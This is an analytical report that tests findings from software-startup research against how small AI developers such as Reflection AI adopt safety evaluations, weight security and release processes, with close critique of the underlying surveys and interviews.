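# Late adoption of safety practices at small AI developers: what research on software startups predicts

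## The finding about software startups and the AI companies it might apply to

A software startup is a young company that builds a new software product while still searching for a business that can grow. Software engineering researchers have studied them since the 1990s, partly because startups must write code, find customers and invent their own ways of working at the same time. Souza, Cico and Machado (2021), in *A Survey on Software Engineering Practices in Brazilian Startups*, found that young companies pick their engineering practices ad hoc, from what the team already knows. Once they begin to grow, they recognise that they could have adopted better practices earlier.

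Small companies that train advanced AI models face a similar choice. They have to decide when to start testing their models for dangerous abilities, when to start protecting trained models from theft, and when to settle who can call off a release. If they behave like software startups, they will improvise on all of this for a while and later regret it. Few researchers have studied these companies directly, so most claims about them are inferences from software startups in general or from startups that build products with AI, which are also a different group.

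### Four predictions

Applied to any young company, the finding yields four predictions:

1. Experience: the company's practices follow what its founders and first staff already know how to do.
2. Trigger: the company adds a missing practice after something goes wrong, or after someone outside demands it. The outsider may be a customer, an investor, or a regulator whose rules start to apply above a certain size.
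3. Late cost: the practice is dearer to introduce late than it would have been early.
4. Regret: people at the company later say they should have started sooner.

The finding as Souza and colleagues state it includes only experience and regret. Trigger and late cost are additions, and they matter a lot. Without late cost, a founder can wish for better testing and still have been right to spend the time on the product. Without a trigger, it is unclear what would make a company stop improvising.

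The prediction that a team's experience shapes its practices can also hold when the prediction of late adoption fails. For example, a company whose first ten engineers all came from a bank may have strict access controls in its first week, because those engineers have never worked any other way. "Ad hoc" means only that nobody planned the choice, which may have been good or bad.

### Stages, maturity and debt

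*A progression model of software engineering goals, challenges, and practices in start-ups* (Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues, 2023) divides a startup's life into four stages. Inception runs from the idea until the first customer receives the first release. During stabilisation, the team reworks the product with customers' help until it can take on more customers without extra effort from the developers. During growth, customers, staff and product variants multiply. By maturity, the company is an established organisation with routines for running and maintaining what it sells. A company that drops its product for a substantially different one (a "pivot") returns to inception, however many people it employs.

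Process maturity is the extent to which a company defines, repeats and checks its ways of working rather than improvising. At the low end, the engineer who wrote a piece of code decides whether it is good enough. At the high end, the code must pass tests set out in a written rule, the tests run every time, and someone occasionally checks that people follow the rule. An immature company can do excellent work, but the quality depends on who does it. Klotins and colleagues point out that individuals carry all of a startup's knowledge about how to work, so that knowledge disappears when the company closes.

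Technical debt is future work that a company creates for itself by taking a shortcut. Suppose two people write a booking program for a single dental clinic and save perhaps a day by storing every appointment in the clinic's local time, with no record of the time zone. Fixing this before the second clinic signs up would take an afternoon. With two hundred clinics in four time zones, they have to change every stored appointment, every screen that displays a time and every reminder message, and for some old records nobody can work out which zone was meant. Startups often never have to do this work, though, because their products fail first. Klotins and colleagues cite estimates that 75 to 99 percent of startup products achieve nothing meaningful in the market.

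The two programmers deal with most of the consequences of their shortcut themselves, but a patient whose reminder shows the wrong hour misses an appointment, and that loss doesn't fall on the programmers. Harm that a company's shortcut causes to people outside the company is an external cost. In the dental case it is small compared with the technical debt, but for AI developers it may be the larger of the two.

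### The practices at issue

A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model often has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The relevant practices fall into three groups.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including anything dangerous, and what it tends to do. Some evaluations resemble exams, with questions on topics such as growing viruses and expert scores for comparison. In an uplift study, researchers give the model to one group of people but not another, and measure how much further the first group gets with a difficult task. Red-teaming is less scripted, with testers trying whatever they can think of to produce unwanted behavior.

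Weight security means protecting a model's parameters from theft or leakage. It covers who can copy the files, where they are stored, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer.

Safety processes are the organisational part. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. Incident response is the plan for when something goes wrong. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a release, which means little if that person has never been free to use it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has put a template for a safety framework into the public domain, with example wording and blanks to fill in. A company of thirty could therefore produce a respectable document within days, but it would still need to find the qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources that the template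 has sections on.

Size changes what each practice looks like. The entries below are illustrations and come from no survey.

| Practice | In a company of 30 | In a company of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Two researchers run public tests shortly before release and pay an outside firm for the rest | Standing teams for each type of risk test models during training as well as before release |
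| Weight security | Most engineers can reach the weights on a rented cluster; protection rests on passwords and trust | A security department restricts access to named staff, logs copying and hires people to attempt a theft |
| Safety framework | A short document that one person adapted from a template | A long policy with an owner for each part and scheduled revisions |
| Incident response | Whoever is awake posts in the group chat | An on-call rota, written severity levels, rehearsals |
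| Authority to stop a release | The chief executive, who also promised investors the date | A named officer or committee, with a written rule on who may overrule them |

### Small frontier developers in late 2026

A small frontier developer is a company with few staff or little revenue that trains general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. Reflection AI, in New York, is a good running example because it has only just released its first model. According to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded the company in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind, and it is valued at $25 billion. At DeepMind, Antonoglou led post-training for the Gemini models (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), and Laskin led work on reward models, which score a model's answers so that training can favour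 the better ones (Turing Post, 2026). The experience prediction implies that such founders would build a very good training operation first. It is less informative about their safety work, since people who spent years at a large laboratory have at least seen colleagues do it.

The forecasting company FutureSearch puts Reflection's staff at about 230, up from roughly 60 a year earlier, and its funding at about $4.6 billion. Reflection spends around $150 million a month renting computing power from SpaceX, or about $650,000 per employee. When Marshall (2026) covered the launch in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Reflection had not yet set a price for its own hosted service, which was free during a public test.

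The first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Reflection released the weights on October 16, 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass them on. This makes Beam an open-weight model, unlike models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. The weights came with recipes for customising the model. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that they also came with tools for measuring how a customisation changes the model's safety guardrails.

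Reflection doesn't fit the four stages well. It began with coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, and by October 2025 had turned to building a general open model. That change put it back in the inception stage under the rule Klotins and colleagues use for pivots. While it was in that stage, its staff nearly quadrupled, and in May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, five months before it had released one. An ordinary software startup gets customers like these in the growth stage, if ever. So if outside demands are what push companies to adopt better practices, Reflection could have come under that pressure before it had a product.

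Calling Reflection a "frontier" developer is debatable. FutureSearch notes that Reflection's model Beam scored 30 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed it tenth among open-weight models and sixteen points behind the leader. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will reach the frontier in October 2031. The label describes the company's goal, which it is pursuing with more computing power than almost any newcomer has had. The gap between that goal and its current position affects how much harm a lapse at Reflection could do today.

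By its first release, Reflection had put more safety practices in place than a plain reading of the startup finding would suggest. The safety chapter of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it includes pre-deployment tests by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular. By the company's own average, Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. But the schedule was tight. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reported on October 5 that final red-teaming and evaluations were still under way, and the weights were public eleven days later.

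Reflection AI's job adverts are also hard to interpret. Its advert for a safety lead, titled *Member of Technical Staff*, describes a "critical gatekeeper" who checks that every release meets the laboratory's risk thresholds. Another safety post with the same title involves owning the harm policies and red lines, and designing and running uplift studies. For its *Research Program Manager* post, the company wants someone to "help define how model safety and evaluation works" in a small team building "from zero to one". That sounds much like a startup working out its process as it goes. But companies also advertise to replace people and enlarge teams, so the adverts don't establish how much of this safety work existed before Beam shipped.

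Forlini names Thinking Machines Lab as perhaps the most comparable Western company. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded the company, which presented its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The French developer Mistral is further along commercially, and FutureSearch puts its annualised revenue at roughly $312 million two and a half years in. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has far more capital than Reflection by FutureSearch's account, but outsiders can see much less of its progress. This skews the evidence, because researchers can say most about the developers that publish, and a company that publishes its safety tests is probably not typical in how early it ran them.

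Some of these companies may also not stay small and independent for long. In October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). A startup bought by a large company may take on the buyer's processes, and so mature without first having an accident or changing its mind.

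### Where the comparison could break

At least five differences could stop the finding from carrying over to developers like these.

The most visible difference is money. Software startups skip practices partly because they cannot afford the staff. A company that spends $150 million a month on computing can afford a security team, so a lack of money would not explain why it didn't have one.

Many software founders have never worked anywhere with a mature process, but Laskin, Antonoglou, Murati and Sutskever all came from large AI laboratories. The prediction based on founders' experience might therefore be that their companies will adopt safety practices early.

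Technical debt mainly harms the company that accumulated it, which gives the company a reason to regret it. But if somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's network, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, which could put off its evaluations for years without suffering any harm that would make it wish it had started earlier.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone. The dental programmers can fix their time zones later with extra work, but an AI developer cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded or stolen, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. For an open-weight developer, weight security matters until release. After that, safety depends on whether the evaluations done before release were good enough.

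Finally, the harm that a missing practice can do at a software startup grows with the number of customers, while the severe risks of an AI model grow with its capabilities. A software startup therefore tends to need a practice at about the time it can pay for it, but an AI developer may face severe risks while it still has few customers. If a booking program has one customer, its failure affects one clinic. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even with one user, if that user wants to build one.

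## Surveys of software startups

The startup finding can be applied to AI developers only if it holds for ordinary software startups. The survey that states the finding most directly provides weaker evidence for it than the survey's summary suggests. Larger surveys support some parts of the finding fairly well but provide almost no support for others.

### The Brazilian survey

Between September and November 2020, Souza and colleagues surveyed software developers at Brazilian startups online, recruiting them by email and on social networks. They received 158 responses and kept the 140 that met their quality criteria. The questions covered requirements (working out what the software has to do), architecture, testing, maintenance and project management. Respondents also described their company's team, customers and product, which the researchers used to classify each company as being in an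 early, validation or growth stage.

The table gives the main results. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the count out of 26 that would produce each share.

| What developers reported | Share in the paper | Count out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows a software development process | 61.5% | 16 |
| It has a formal process for requirements | 28% | none fits |
| It runs automated tests | 69% | 18 |
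| It tests by hand | 62% | 16 |
| It does no testing | 8% | 2 |
| Developers test their own code | 69% | 18 |
| A developer who didn't write the code tests it | 15% | 4 |
| Customers run tests | 23% | 6 |
| It uses no maintenance technique | 38% | 10 |

Most of these companies had some process and some automated tests, but they chose architecture and tools ad hoc. Souza and colleagues write that teams based architecture decisions on what they already knew and picked tools mainly from those they had heard of, but they give no figures for either claim.

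The evidence that startups regret their early choices is thinner. According to Souza and colleagues, growing startups realise that these choices have hurt quality and slowed development, and they now have to clear up the accumulated problems while adding tests and documentation. But the paper reports no question about regret and no table that separates results by stage. They also write that startups at all three stages use a similar set of practices. They add, again without figures, that growing companies put more weight on automated testing, automated security checks and fast delivery. Since they questioned each developer only once, any difference between stages is a difference between companies, not a change observed within one company.

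The sample may also be much smaller than 140. The paper mentions "26 startups" when it describes the companies, and its figure of 61.5 percent matches 16 out of 26 but no count out of 140 (86 is 61.4 percent and 87 is 62.1). Nearly all the other shares are whole numbers, which 140 answers could also produce, but 26 answers can produce only 27 different percentages, and almost all of the printed ones are among them. For example, the shares for developers' years of experience are 12, 31, 19, 15 and 23 percent, which match 3, 8, 5, 4 and 6 people, or 26 in total. The figures on company size, customers and stage fit 23 answers instead.

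If the 140 developers worked at 26 companies, that would explain the company figures, but not why the figures for developers' experience are also in twenty-sixths. The questionnaire also didn't ask respondents to name their employer, so it is hard to see how the researchers could have grouped them by company. Perhaps they calculated the percentages from an early batch of answers. A full table of responses would settle the question, and the paper refers readers to supplementary material on the research archive Zenodo.

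The stage shares are 52, 17 and 30 percent. If these are shares of 23 companies, 12 were early, 4 were in validation and 7 were growing, so all the survey's evidence on growing startups would come from seven companies. Even if all seven had reported regret, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of growing startups with regrets would run from 59 to 100 percent. If five had, it would run from 29 to 96 percent. These intervals also assume a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers recruited through social media. If the 30 percent applies to all 140 developers, the growth group has 42 people and the claim has better support, though some of them may have joined after the early choices were made.

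The survey barely reached growth-phase startups, but Cico, one of its three authors, later published *Growth Phase Startups Software Engineering Practices* (2022), a data set of semi-structured interviews from such startups in Norway, the United States and Brazil.

### Practices at different stages

The progression model by Klotins and colleagues is based on a better sample. Their questionnaire had 85 questions, many with several parts, and was open from December 2016 until the middle of 2017. Of the 369 people who started it, 84 gave usable answers, each about a different startup. Fifteen startups were in inception, 24 in stabilisation, 26 in growth and 15 in maturity, and four didn't state a stage. Founders gave 62 of the usable answers.

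Some practices did differ between stages. About half of the startups in the first three stages had a product roadmap, against 87 percent of the mature ones. The share that compared two versions of a feature on live users rose from 6 percent in inception to 34 percent in maturity, probably because such comparisons need many users. Budgeting and scheduling moved from intuition to defined processes with tools across the stages.

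Testing is the closest thing in these surveys to evaluating an AI model. Klotins and colleagues found that it differed little between startups at different stages. Informal manual testing was the most common method at every stage, although mature companies had begun to replace it with more organised testing. About a third of all the startups were trying to automate tests.

Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2021) used the same questionnaire in *Use of Agile Practices in Start-up Companies* to study 56 agile practices. (Agile development means building software in short cycles and adjusting the plan as customers respond.) Fifty-one of the 84 startups described their development as agile and iterative, and only ten called it ad hoc. However, the startups seemed to adopt practices one at a time, without following any complete method. The researchers found no clear trend in how often companies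 used each practice across product stages, team sizes or skill levels.

Only 39 companies, 57 percent of those that answered the checklist, reported using version control, which records every change to the code so that developers can undo mistakes. Sixteen respondents left the checklist blank. The share is low for a practice that costs almost nothing, but some respondents may have used version control and grown tired of ticking boxes. Klotins and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from what respondents did not report.

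A much larger online survey, from 2013 and 2014, covered 1,526 software startups but only five practices. More than 64 percent of those that answered released a new version at least every three weeks, and more than 57 percent planned only about six weeks ahead. Practices that protect quality were less common. Just under 45 percent regularly tidied existing code without changing what it did. About 32 percent wrote tests as soon as they wrote features, and a quarter never wrote tests.

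In that survey, early testing showed no significant link with the stage of the product. Tidying code and short-term planning did vary by stage, but the percentages rose and fell without a pattern. The analysis could not go much deeper because the survey had one question per practice and the researchers had not designed it.

Together, the larger surveys fit poorly with the idea that startups improvise at first and adopt good practices as they grow. For testing in particular, the results are more consistent with some startups testing properly from the beginning and many others never doing so. But the questions were crude. On the agile checklist, a company with one automated test gives the same answer as a company with ten thousand, so a practice could deepen a lot during growth without changing the company's answers.

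It is also unclear how much of this is specific to startups. Klotins and colleagues conclude from the 84 cases that startups largely face the same challenges and use the same practices as established companies. They think startups differ in having to develop every area of engineering at once, with little room for serious mistakes. They sent their questionnaire only to startups, so the comparison relies on other people's studies of established firms. The paper on the larger survey also notes that software organisations in general use speed practices more than quality practices. If the whole industry skimps on tests, a company's youth is a weaker predictor of its testing than the original finding implies.

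### How common regret is

The 84-case questionnaire directly asked questions like "what would you have done differently?", so it is much better evidence on regret than the Brazilian survey.

Startups in the growth and maturity stages said that more test automation, better testing skills and more systematic testing would have helped. Two of the mature companies wanted a dedicated tester, and one respondent complained that nobody took responsibility for testing when it was everybody's job. Of the 41 companies in the last two stages, 33 said they needed specialist skills and had trouble finding them. They often added that bringing in specialists earlier would have helped.

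People at growing startups do express this regret, but they express many others too. Nearly all respondents who reflected on how they had worked out requirements, including those whose companies had closed, wished they had spent more time with customers. Seven of the 24 startups in stabilisation regretted adding features in the belief that more features would bring success. These are regrets about having built the wrong thing, and a founder who had followed the advice to test more might have had less time for customers and regretted that instead. One company still in inception wished it had scheduled its work better, so regret about engineering practice can begin before growth.

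The wording of the question also matters. Respondents were asked what they would do differently, which almost anyone can answer, but not what they were glad to have left until later. Klotins and colleagues also found that practitioners judged their teams' performance significantly more harshly when looking back. That could be because they had learned something or because they already knew the outcome.

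### Whether delay makes things dearer

The best survey evidence on the consequences of delay concerns technical debt. In *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups*, Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2023) used 86 cases from the same questionnaire as the progression model, so their results are not independent of it. They avoided the term "technical debt" and asked respondents how far they agreed, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much), with statements about symptoms, such as requirements documents that were hard to understand.

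Testing had the worst median rating, at 3, compared with 2 for documentation, architecture and code. Architecture debt changed over time as the late-cost prediction implies. Startups that had not yet released a product reported almost none. Ratings rose after the first release, peaked during growth and fell slightly in maturity. Klotins and colleagues suggest that marketing exposes old shortcuts because the product suddenly has to support different kinds of customers and a series of unplanned features.

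One respondent in the progression study said that an inexperienced developer had started the product and made many poor design decisions. Correcting them would have been trivial early on, but with a larger product and more users, simple corrections "can take weeks now".

The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly two answers were associated, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They treated 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as strong. Code debt had a V of 0.445 with quality problems and 0.471 with lost productivity. Architecture debt had somewhat weaker associations with both. They found no significant association between testing debt and either outcome.

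This is a problem for the late-cost prediction, since testing was where startups had fallen furthest behind. One possible explanation is that few companies tested well, which leaves little to compare the others with. The sample was also too small to detect weak effects, and the smallest significant association in the paper had a V of 0.285. Informal testing may also have been good enough. Respondents in the progression study said that few defects reached customers, and Klotins and colleagues suggest that the products were small and the first users forgiving. That would offer an AI developer little reassurance, because customers who are happy with a model have no reason to check whether it also helps people make weapons.

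Startups that were still active reported less technical debt than those that had closed or been acquired. The authors suggest that debt may cause companies to fail, but people may also remember a failed company's code as worse than it was. For acquired companies, the authors suggest that a new team sees debt that the old team had worked around without noticing. The sample also includes few failed companies, which limits the comparison.

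None of these surveys measured how much effort it takes to introduce a practice early versus late. Architecture debt is a decent proxy because developers build other code on top of a bad design. It is a poor proxy for a practice like writing an incident plan, which may take about as long in the third year as in the first.

### Experience and triggers

Of the four predictions, the one about experience has the strongest survey support, though that support is only moderate. In the 84 cases, less skilled teams were less inclined to test thoroughly (V of 0.366) or to avoid badly structured code (0.342). Nine respondents said their team had worked together before, and such teams brought established roles and ways of working from earlier projects. This is consistent with Souza and colleagues' report that Brazilian developers chose tools they already knew. Teams that valued good engineering practice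 were also more likely to use automated tests and to merge code changes frequently.

Most teams claimed to know better practices than they followed. Among the causes of debt, respondents to the technical debt survey rated shortages of time and resources highest and poor attitudes to good practice lowest. A team that understands testing but skips it for lack of time needs money or a later deadline, while a team that has never learned to test needs to hire someone. Researchers may be unable to use self-reports to distinguish these teams. Founders gave about three quarters of the responses, and they rated their company's planning and engineering significantly higher than employees and contractors did. More experienced respondents viewed their team's attitudes to good practice more negatively.

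The trigger prediction has the weakest support, largely because surveys of this kind are unsuited to testing it. In the agile study, companies that used templates and checklists for writing requirements reported worse code, and companies that tracked their speed of work closely reported worse attitudes to good engineering. Klotins and colleagues suggest that startups may have adopted these practices in response to problems, but they also say the practices may have caused the problems, exposed them, or been unrelated to them.

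The study's 22 significant associations between 56 practices and 11 features of products and teams could be due to chance. If the researchers tested every pair, they ran about 600 tests, and about 30 would look significant by chance at a threshold of 5 percent. The expected number is probably somewhat lower, because the tests they used produce fewer false positives when few companies have adopted a practice. Even so, finding 22 gives little reason to believe any particular association, including the links with automated testing that support the experience prediction.

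Outside demands don't always lead startups to adopt better practices either, and a demanding customer can lead them to take shortcuts. In the 84-case study, startups in regulated fields such as medicine drew requirements from standards and laws, as the trigger prediction implies. But in the debt survey, startups that occasionally tailored their product to one customer reported more code debt than those that never did. The researchers suspect that companies short of resources take on such work to keep an important customer.

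The surveys moderately support the experience prediction, and also the regret prediction if it doesn't assume that regret is mainly about engineering practices or begins with growth. They support the late-cost prediction for architecture and code but not for testing, and they barely test the trigger prediction. A questionnaire that people fill in once can't establish whether the problem or the practice came first. To establish the order, researchers need accounts of how events unfolded inside companies, such as those in an analysis of 88 startup experience reports.

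## Interviews, post-mortems and observation inside software startups

### Where the first process comes from

A startup's first way of working usually comes from somebody's previous job. In *An Investigation into Software Development Process Formation in Software Start-ups*, Coleman and O'Connor (2008) studied how 21 Irish software product companies, with between 3 and 160 employees, got their first process, meaning the steps for planning, writing and checking code. They held 25 interviews with senior staff, including three repeat interviews to check the analysis.

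The strongest influence Coleman and O'Connor found on a company's process was the background of the person who managed development. Company 8 used the Rational Unified Process, a detailed method for running software projects, because the man it hired to lead its technology "brought that with him". The manager at Company 11 brought the same method, and the manager at Company 12 brought Extreme Programming, which is much lighter. Another company hired several senior developers at once and tried to combine the processes they had used elsewhere. Coleman and O'Connor think a startup lacks the resources to find out which process would suit it best, so it takes one that somebody already understands.

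Every company in the study adapted the method its manager brought, usually by dropping parts of it. The product manager at Company 14 said that very little of their process still resembled the original. The founder's background mostly influenced management style, which affected how strictly developers had to follow the process. The chief executive of Company 3 suspected developers of using process as an excuse for not getting things done.

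Some customers left the manager little choice about process. Company 6 sold to pharmaceutical firms, which must audit their suppliers under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Every client spent two days examining how Company 6 made its software, so the company had a rigorous process from the first day. This is the kind of outside demand described in the trigger prediction, but it came before any growth or accident. Company 16, which was developing medical software, postponed a similar demand by starting with a training product that needed no FDA approval. That let it build its core technology and earn some revenue before moving into surgery, where approval was necessary. When a rule applies only to certain uses, a startup can choose a first product that falls outside it.

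The evidence is incomplete because the original development manager had left or changed jobs in many of the companies, and in some the researchers relied on second-hand accounts. Managers may also overrate the importance of their own experience. But people probably remember correctly which method a manager arrived with, and the pattern held across companies with very different customers.

Smaller studies support this. For *Software Startup Practices*, Kemell, Ravaska and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 13 startups, most with fewer than ten employees. One common practice was to start with tools the team knew and then try others. *Analysis of Software Engineering Practices in General Software and Machine Learning Startups* (Lakha, Bhetwal and Eisty, 2023) reviews nine interviews that Melegati and colleagues conducted at Brazilian startups. Founders or managers largely chose the practices,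 and startups with mature ways of handling requirements had usually adopted them because the market forced them to.

*The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development* (2021) covers interviews with 40 startups and offers a more general explanation, effectuation. In this theory, entrepreneurs start with the skills, contacts and money they have and work out what they can do with them, instead of setting a goal and then gathering the means. Choosing a familiar tool would be one example of how founders make most decisions.

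### From speed to slowdown

Coleman and O'Connor explain where a company's process comes from, but not what happens to a company with hardly any process. Giardino, Paternoster and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this with the Greenfield Startup Model in *Software Development in Startup Companies*. They interviewed one chief executive or chief technology officer at each of 13 startups for about an hour and built the model from the transcripts. All but one of the companies had released a first product within six months of having the idea.

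The model is a causal chain. The table shows its main links, with an example of what founders reported and an assessment of the evidence.

| Link | Example from a founder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce time, staff and expertise make speed the priority | At C3, investors wanted features and engineers wanted to improve them; reaching the market quickly won | Founders describing their own reasons |
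| Speed leaves little room for quality work | C4 ranked development speed above every aspect of quality | Founders describing their own reasons |
| Missing quality work builds up technical debt | C8 got about 5 percent of its data structure wrong and had to redo a lot of code | Founders' judgement in hindsight |
| Debt slows the company down when it grows | C7 had to move its product from custom code to a standard framework while hiring developers | Largely inferred from founders' accounts |

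The researchers did not directly observe any of these links. They asked for project plans, meeting notes and bug records to check the interviews against, but no company gave them access. The first two links are still fairly credible because founders know why they hurried, and the third is partly true by definition.

The late-cost prediction depends on the last link, which has the weakest support. Only four of the 13 companies had more than ten employees when interviewed, and three had no more people than when they started. Nobody measured how fast any of them worked before and after growing. Companies also slow down for reasons unrelated to technical debt, such as new developers having to learn the product and founders spending more time on the business. The interviews can't show how much of the slowdown came from debt, or whether it was temporary, as the model predicts.

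The founders cared a lot about whether the product was easy to use, because users would otherwise leave. Engineers wrote a reasonable number of automated tests where a fault could lose data or seriously damage the product or its users. The startups put less effort into quality where they expected early users to forgive faults. If AI developers behave the same way, they will test first for failures that their own customers would notice.

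Founders disagreed about whether the shortcuts had been mistakes. C6 skipped a standard framework to get its first version out faster and later thought that using one would have been worthwhile. C7 took a similar shortcut and found the repair "really painful", but did not regret the shortcut because it had been "the only way". C11 also preferred to lose some speed during growth rather than time at the start. Founders can therefore agree that a practice is harder to add late and still disagree about whether they should have added it early.

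### What founders write afterwards

Giardino and colleagues acknowledge that most of the companies they studied were successful and that they lack the perspective of failed ones. Post-mortems fill some of that gap. *Software Engineering Anti-patterns in Start-ups* (Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and Gorschek, 2023) draws on 88 experience reports from an online collection, averaging 1,774 words each. Founders or other leading figures wrote the reports after a major event such as a sale or a closure. The researchers grouped recurring failure scenarios into three "anti-patterns", each with symptoms, causes and possible remedies.

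The first is product uncertainty, when a team doesn't know what its customers want. The team may have only a vague idea of what the product is for, or mistake friends' polite interest for demand. One startup, Disruptive Media, kept adding features because the photo site Flickr had them or because somebody had asked.

The second is poor product quality. A team chooses technology that is immature or that it doesn't understand, never decides how good the product has to be, or lets the design fall behind what the business needs. Parceld's developers shared code through Dropbox before they switched to GitHub, and the switch came too late for some of the code. Flowtab's app failed at a launch involving many partners and customers.

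The third is the breakup of the team through mistrust, unclear authority, exhaustion or badly chosen colleagues. This is especially damaging in a startup because the person who leaves may be the only one who knows how something works.

Only the second anti-pattern is mainly about the kind of practice in the startup finding, and it also includes the opposite mistake of starting too early. Klotins and colleagues describe two common pitfalls, investing heavily in a product's design early on and neglecting the design, then patching it after each failure. Some founders therefore regret having started too early. Saaspire, for example, built a custom platform to support its future products, but the platform created so much extra work that the company concluded it had over-engineered its systems.

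Hindsight can distort these reports. The people who wrote them also chose to publish them, and someone who has just closed a company has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Klotins and colleagues tried to address this by separating symptoms from causes, so that "we ran out of money" might become "we planned badly because we lacked experience". Such interpretations may well be right, but they are based on short accounts, and there is little to check them against. There is also no comparison group, and many successful startups may also have had a vague idea of their product and a chief technology officer who quit.

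The sample includes failed companies, with 63 of the 88 closed or inactive by June 2016, but Klotins and colleagues warn that surviving and acquired companies are still over-represented.

### What makes a startup change

Testing the trigger prediction requires evidence about what happened just before a company adopted a practice. *The Evolution of Requirements Practices in Software Startups* (Gralha, Damian and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to providing it. The study examined how 16 startups changed the way they decided what to build, including how they handled planning, technical debt and product quality. It concluded that the startups made these changes in reaction to events rather than as part of a plan.

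*Requirements Practices in Software Startups*, a student paper by Hoff, gives a second-hand account of a study in which researchers interviewed startup staff, observed them for whole days and sat in on project meetings. The researchers sorted each practice into three phases, from unstructured to formal. With technical debt, for example, a startup first knows about it and accepts it, then starts recording it, and finally schedules work to reduce it.

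Eight turning points moved companies from one phase to the next:

- the number of clients
- input from clients
- negative feedback
- how many clients stay
- revenue
- the number of employees
- the number of people working remotely or at flexible hours
- the number of features or products

This is the best support for the trigger prediction from inside software startups, though several of the triggers are very broad. A growing company is always adding employees, so headcount will have risen before almost any change, whether or not it caused the change. Age and size didn't determine how advanced a company's practices were. One ten-year-old company had not reached the formal phase in any practice, and its staff described stress and long hours. A four-year-old company with 11 to 20 employees was among the most advanced.

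None of the eight turning points is harm to somebody outside the company, except a client who complains. The list also suggests that an AI developer could adopt different practices at very different times. Reflection AI, for example, grew quickly before it had released a model. Growth like that would push it towards written documentation and more organised communication, but it could hardly have begun to receive the negative customer feedback that pushes startups to care more about quality.

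Smaller studies of testing have results as mixed as the surveys'. Lakha and colleagues describe a study by Pompermaier and colleagues of eight startups in a Brazilian technology park. None tested its first version, but three quarters did some testing on the next one. *An Empirical Investigation on Software Practices in Growth Phase Startups* reports that a lack of automated testing and of documentation recurred among seven startups that were already growing, and presents these patterns as hypotheses for a larger survey. The two results are compatible given such small samples, but the second is a reason not to assume that growth alone improves testing.

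Gralha and colleagues also found that moving through the phases was not essential to a startup's success, although it had significant effects on the product and the employees. A company could do well with immature practices, but its staff might work long evenings as a result.

### Three years in one company

Most of these studies rely on what people remember, but *A Three-Year Participant Observation of Software Startup Software Evolution* (Ko, 2017) draws on records written at the time. Ko, a researcher at the University of Washington, co-founded AnswerDash, a Seattle company whose software answered questions from visitors to its customers' websites. As its chief technology officer from late 2012 to the end of 2015, she kept a daily diary and archived more than 15,000 emails. She later drew nine claims about software work from these records, and the chief executive and the head of engineering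 checked the claims against their own experience.

The prediction about experience closely fits the company's first weeks. In mid-December 2012, a customer wanted to launch in January. Ko had two weeks to build a working product and no time to learn newer tools, so she used PHP and other older technology she already knew. Feature requests soon required more than the 15 hours a week she could spare from her university job, and meeting them meant taking on more technical debt.

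Ko thought the technical debt was worth it if it helped the company raise money, because the money would pay for engineers to build something better. In December 2013 AnswerDash raised $2.54 million, and the new team rebuilt the product. Ko had worried that her rushed code would put off recruits, but many of them liked the idea of starting again. By the time she left, the company had seven developers, extensive automated tests, code reviews and daily releases.

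Investors' money made this change possible, but Ko had intended it all along. This differs slightly from the reactive changes that Gralha and colleagues describe. A founder can deliberately put off a practice with a fair idea of when to adopt it, and the delay looks the same as neglect to outsiders until the money arrives.

According to Ko, AnswerDash never had enough test coverage, even after the rebuild, but this caused few failures. Most of those failures came from situations that nobody had thought of, and so nobody would have written tests for them. The team relied on monitoring instead and usually had a fix running within an hour of an alert. Monitoring is a sensible substitute for tests when a company runs the software on its own servers and can replace it at any time, but an AI developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights.

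Some early decisions did take a lot of work to change later. Turning a yes-or-no field in the database into one with three values meant finding all the code that used it, redesigning the screens that displayed it, retraining staff and warning customers. The most striking example in Ko's account was a feature for grouping similar tags on customers' questions, which she had built in case it proved useful later. Hardly anyone used it, but other code came to depend on it, and it took up hundreds of hours of the company's time. This fits the prediction that early decisions are hard to reverse, but the decision here was to add a feature rather than take a shortcut, and doing less at the beginning would have saved work.

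AnswerDash also made decisions that put some of the risk on other people. It put off fixing security weaknesses that it considered low-risk so that it could release a feature sooner, and many of the engineers thought this was borderline unethical. On another occasion, the team found a defect that lost customers' data and would take a major redesign to fix. Some engineers thought any data loss was unacceptable, while others wanted to know how often it happened. Nobody knew, because the company had no logs for that feature and didn't want to ask customers for fear of losing their trust. Ko used her authority to settle the argument. In both cases, the engineers knew about good practice but lacked the power to insist on it.

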